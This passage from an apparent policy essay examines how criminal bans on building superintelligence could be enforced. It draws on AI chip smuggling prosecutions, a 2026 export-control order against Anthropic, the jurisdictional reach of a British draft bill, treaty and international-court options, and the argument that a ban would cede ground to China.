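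So far the threat of punishment has apparently kept these companies from starting a pregnancy in the United States, but it has not stopped them from preparing for one. AI developers might respond to a ban similarly, by doing all the research the law permitted, campaigning to change the law, and looking for a country where the last step was legal. A data centre that draws 40 megawatts is harder to move than an embryo clinic, but a trained model is a file that a company could send abroad in hours.

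The table compares these bans with the proposed one. The prison terms are American.

| Banned act | Maximum prison term | What else holds people back | Known private violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a nuclear weapon | Life | Scarce material, no lawful customers | None |
| Making a biological weapon | Life | Stigma, technical difficulty, no lawful customers | A few |
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Usually 1 year for a first offence | Stigma, safer alternatives | One known case, in China |
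| Exporting advanced AI chips without a required licence | 20 years | Very little | Many alleged |
| Building superintelligence | 20 years (proposed) | Scarce chips and staff, which the leading developers already have | None yet |

In the table, the bans with the best and worst compliance records both carry long prison sentences. Violations seem to depend much more on whether ordinary businesses can get the materials and make money from them.

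### Smuggled chips

Export controls are the closest existing test of whether a 20-year sentence deters people in the AI industry. Anyone who wilfully breaks them can receive up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. Since October 2022 the rules have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, where buyers will pay well above the American price.

Some people have smuggled chips despite the risk of prosecution. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through a small company they ran. In December the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

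A much larger case followed in March 2026. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. If the allegations are true, the threat of 20 years in prison failed to deter a wealthy senior executive with a reputation to lose. Such an executive is much more like an AI founder than a burglar or cult leader is.

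Prosecutions show that the penalty failed to stop some people, but not how many others it deterred. Large American chip companies do not openly ship banned chips to China, although they could earn billions from it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but the true figure could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion.

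A low chance of conviction can explain much of this. A 10% chance of five years in prison is an expected penalty of six months, which some people would accept for $10 million. Prosecutors were also enforcing a rule that the government was reconsidering. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell one of the two chips involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

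### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, complied when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

Both the smugglers and Anthropic faced export-control law, so they probably behaved differently because violations by smugglers are harder to detect. A smuggler can hide behind a shell company and a false label, while anyone with an account could have seen within minutes whether Anthropic's models were still available. Anthropic also knew exactly what the government wanted, because it had received an order. This supports the case for suspension orders like those in ControlAI's draft, and the view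 that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

But compliance was cheap. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year would lose $2.6 billion if it sold nothing for 19 days, and Anthropic could keep selling its older models. Giving up superintelligence for good might cost hundreds of times as much. The order also concerned a public product, which outsiders can check far more easily than a model that a company uses only internally. And one company obeying one order is weak evidence of how others would act, especially since its leaders were about to call for the whole industry to slow down.

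### Where a national law stops

Anthropic is an American company, so the US government could easily enforce a law against it. Britain would find enforcement harder, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters and data centres in the United States. Section 38 of ControlAI's draft limits its offences to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts if "a substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Work done wholly abroad is not by itself an offence.

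Suppose researchers in London design a forbidden model and train it on chips in Texas. The design is probably a substantial part of the technical steps, so the work would count as British even though the computing was done in Texas. An executive in California who ordered the work would also be guilty, because the draft covers anyone who directs or materially influences work in Britain. The court could consider who approved the budget, set the objectives and allocated the chips.

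The company could avoid all this by moving the London team to Zurich. British researchers who moved with it would commit no offence under the draft, even if they remained British citizens and came home at weekends. That makes the draft weaker than the law on chemical weapons, which applies to British nationals abroad. The move might even make Britain less safe in one respect, since the government would lose its power to inspect the team and the finished system would be just as dangerous.

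The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* applies to any person "inside or outside of the United States", wording that Congress added in 2004. But a court still needs custody of the defendant. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes under their own laws too, and many, including China, refuse to extradite their own citizens.

Even a friendly country may be unwilling to arrest a foreign developer if it fears retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. Meng went home in September 2021 under a deferred prosecution agreement, and China released the two men at almost the same time. A country that arrested the head of a Chinese AI laboratory could expect similar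 treatment.

### Following people and chips

Governments have more power over their own citizens than over foreigners. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Within days, suppliers of chip-making equipment were pulling American staff out of those factories. The rule could have an effect without anyone needing to go to prison, because the staff were identifiable and had valuable passports and careers, and their employers had a lot to lose.

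A similar rule for AI research has already been proposed in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities. Violators would face fines of up to $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals, and would lose their federal contracts and licences. Exporting AI technology to China would carry the existing criminal penalties, including prison. The bill is meant to keep the United States ahead of China rather than to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and an American could still do the same research in Abu Dhabi. Lawmakers could close that gap by forbidding the research everywhere, as the nuclear law does. Foreign companies could still hire foreign engineers, but many of the world's best AI researchers are American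 citizens or want to become citizens.

Export controls on chips give governments some power over developers they could never arrest. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan bill *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* would require a licence to export certain chips. A foreign developer that can't get enough of them can't train the largest models, whatever its own country's law allows. American and allied companies still dominate the design and production of the best chips, so the approach could work for some years. However, the smuggling cases show how many chips still get through. Smuggling a few per cent of the chips hardly matters when the aim is to keep a rival behind, but it could be enough for the one training run that a ban is meant to prevent. Tight controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would eventually end this power.

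### Treaties and an international court

A treaty could close these gaps by requiring every member to pass the same criminal law, as the chemical weapons treaty does. Extradition would be easier because the act would be a crime in both countries, and fewer countries would offer a refuge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to today's AI. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and it depends on the United States and China leading it. Members would limit the size of training runs and track chips to check that nobody cheated.

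Treaty crimes can be hard to apply in domestic courts. Prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, under the American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty after she spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a case, because Congress had not made clear that it meant the law to reach local assaults. Judges might similarly read an AI crime narrowly if its wording came from a diplomatic compromise.

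A United Nations Security Council resolution can take effect faster than a treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups. It bound all UN members at once, without each having to ratify it. A similar resolution would suit superintelligence because private companies are developing it. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so it would need the same agreement between Washington and Beijing as a treaty would.

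Some countries might pass the required law and never enforce it. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests borrowing from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Under its principle of complementarity, the court acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute. Applied to AI, this would let each government deal with its own developers but allow an international prosecutor to act when a government protected one of them. Pearce is also concerned about a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does forbidden work in one country and profits from it in another. ICC members must hand over suspects and evidence, and a similar duty would help when a company's engineers, chips and offices are in different places.

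Pearce admits that the ICC is an imperfect model. It can prosecute only people, not companies, its crimes are much more obviously evil than an illegal training run, and he thinks it unlikely that governments would give such a court power over AI. The court's membership and record raise further doubts. The United States and China are not members, and without them it would have no routine power over most frontier developers. Its first defendant, the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, arrived in The Hague in 2006 and was convicted six years later. When President Putin visited Mongolia in 2024, the government ignored its duty as a member to arrest him.

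The principle of complementarity may still be worth copying without the court. A treaty could let any member prosecute a developer whose own government had refused to act, and could bar that developer's models from every member's market. The sales ban would probably deter a company more than prosecution, since it could be enforced without arresting the executives.

### Whether a ban hands the lead to China

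All these measures take time, and opponents of the bills argue that a country that bans superintelligence first will lose the race. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that supports technological innovation, responded to the American bill by saying that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". It argued that a ban would therefore give Beijing a strategic advantage and leave the risks in place. It also sees the worst risks as speculative and the benefits of more capable AI as already visible.

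The sponsors reply that they do not want the United States to stop alone. Their bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. ControlAI's draft would require the British government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year.

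These duties are much weaker than the bans they accompany. The British draft would take effect three months after becoming law, whether or not any other country had agreed to anything. A government can comply by seeking an agreement, even if it never gets one. A legislature worried about China could instead write a law that took effect only when other named countries passed matching ones. That would answer ITIF's objection, but the race would continue in the meantime.

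In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that Britain should first ban superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition, because no government gains from a technology that nobody can control. This is persuasive if governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that expected to control it would also expect huge gains, and its rivals' restraint would make those gains easier to win.

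*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the idea that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that leads in AI are short, citing a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He sees little sense in sacrificing safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. But Abiri is defending regulation in general, and this evidence counts against a ban. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they could soon overtake American companies that had stopped.

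How much foreign developers would gain from an American ban depends on why they have caught up so fast. If they mostly copy American methods, a ban would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they would have made the same discoveries anyway, a ban would delay AGI only by the length of the American lead.

Some invented figures show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that an American company would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of disaster, and a foreign one with a 30% risk. A ban at home that merely changed the winner would add 10 percentage points. But suppose the ban also gave other countries a reason to sign an agreement that removed the risk entirely, and let a be the chance that they do. The ban then lowers the overall risk if

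30% × (1 − a) < 20%

which means that a must exceed one-third. If the two companies are equally dangerous, any chance of an agreement is enough. Someone who sees Chinese leadership in AI as a disaster in itself will want a much higher chance. The penalty in the bill hardly enters this argument, since a ban that no American company dared to break would still depend on what other governments did.

### Governments as developers

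Some of those governments, including ones that pass the bans, may want to build the system themselves. American law, as published on GovInfo, forbids private persons to make nuclear weapons but lets the president authorise the Defense Department to make them. This ban kept companies from building their own weapons but did not slow the race between states. Congress first passed it in 1946, when the country had fewer than a dozen bombs, and by 1967 the government had more than 31,000.

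ControlAI's draft does better on this point because its prohibitions bind the Crown, meaning the British state. A minister could not authorise a secret military project without breaking the law. But the Home Secretary, who would be responsible for enforcing it, would sit in the same cabinet as the Defence Secretary who had ordered the project. The American bill applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so Congress would have to say plainly that the ban also covered the Pentagon. Otherwise, engineers from the closed projects might go to work there.

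A government can also protect a developer without owning it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, because Khan was a national hero for helping to build Pakistan's nuclear bomb. He spent about five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, and it gave him a state funeral when he died in 2021.
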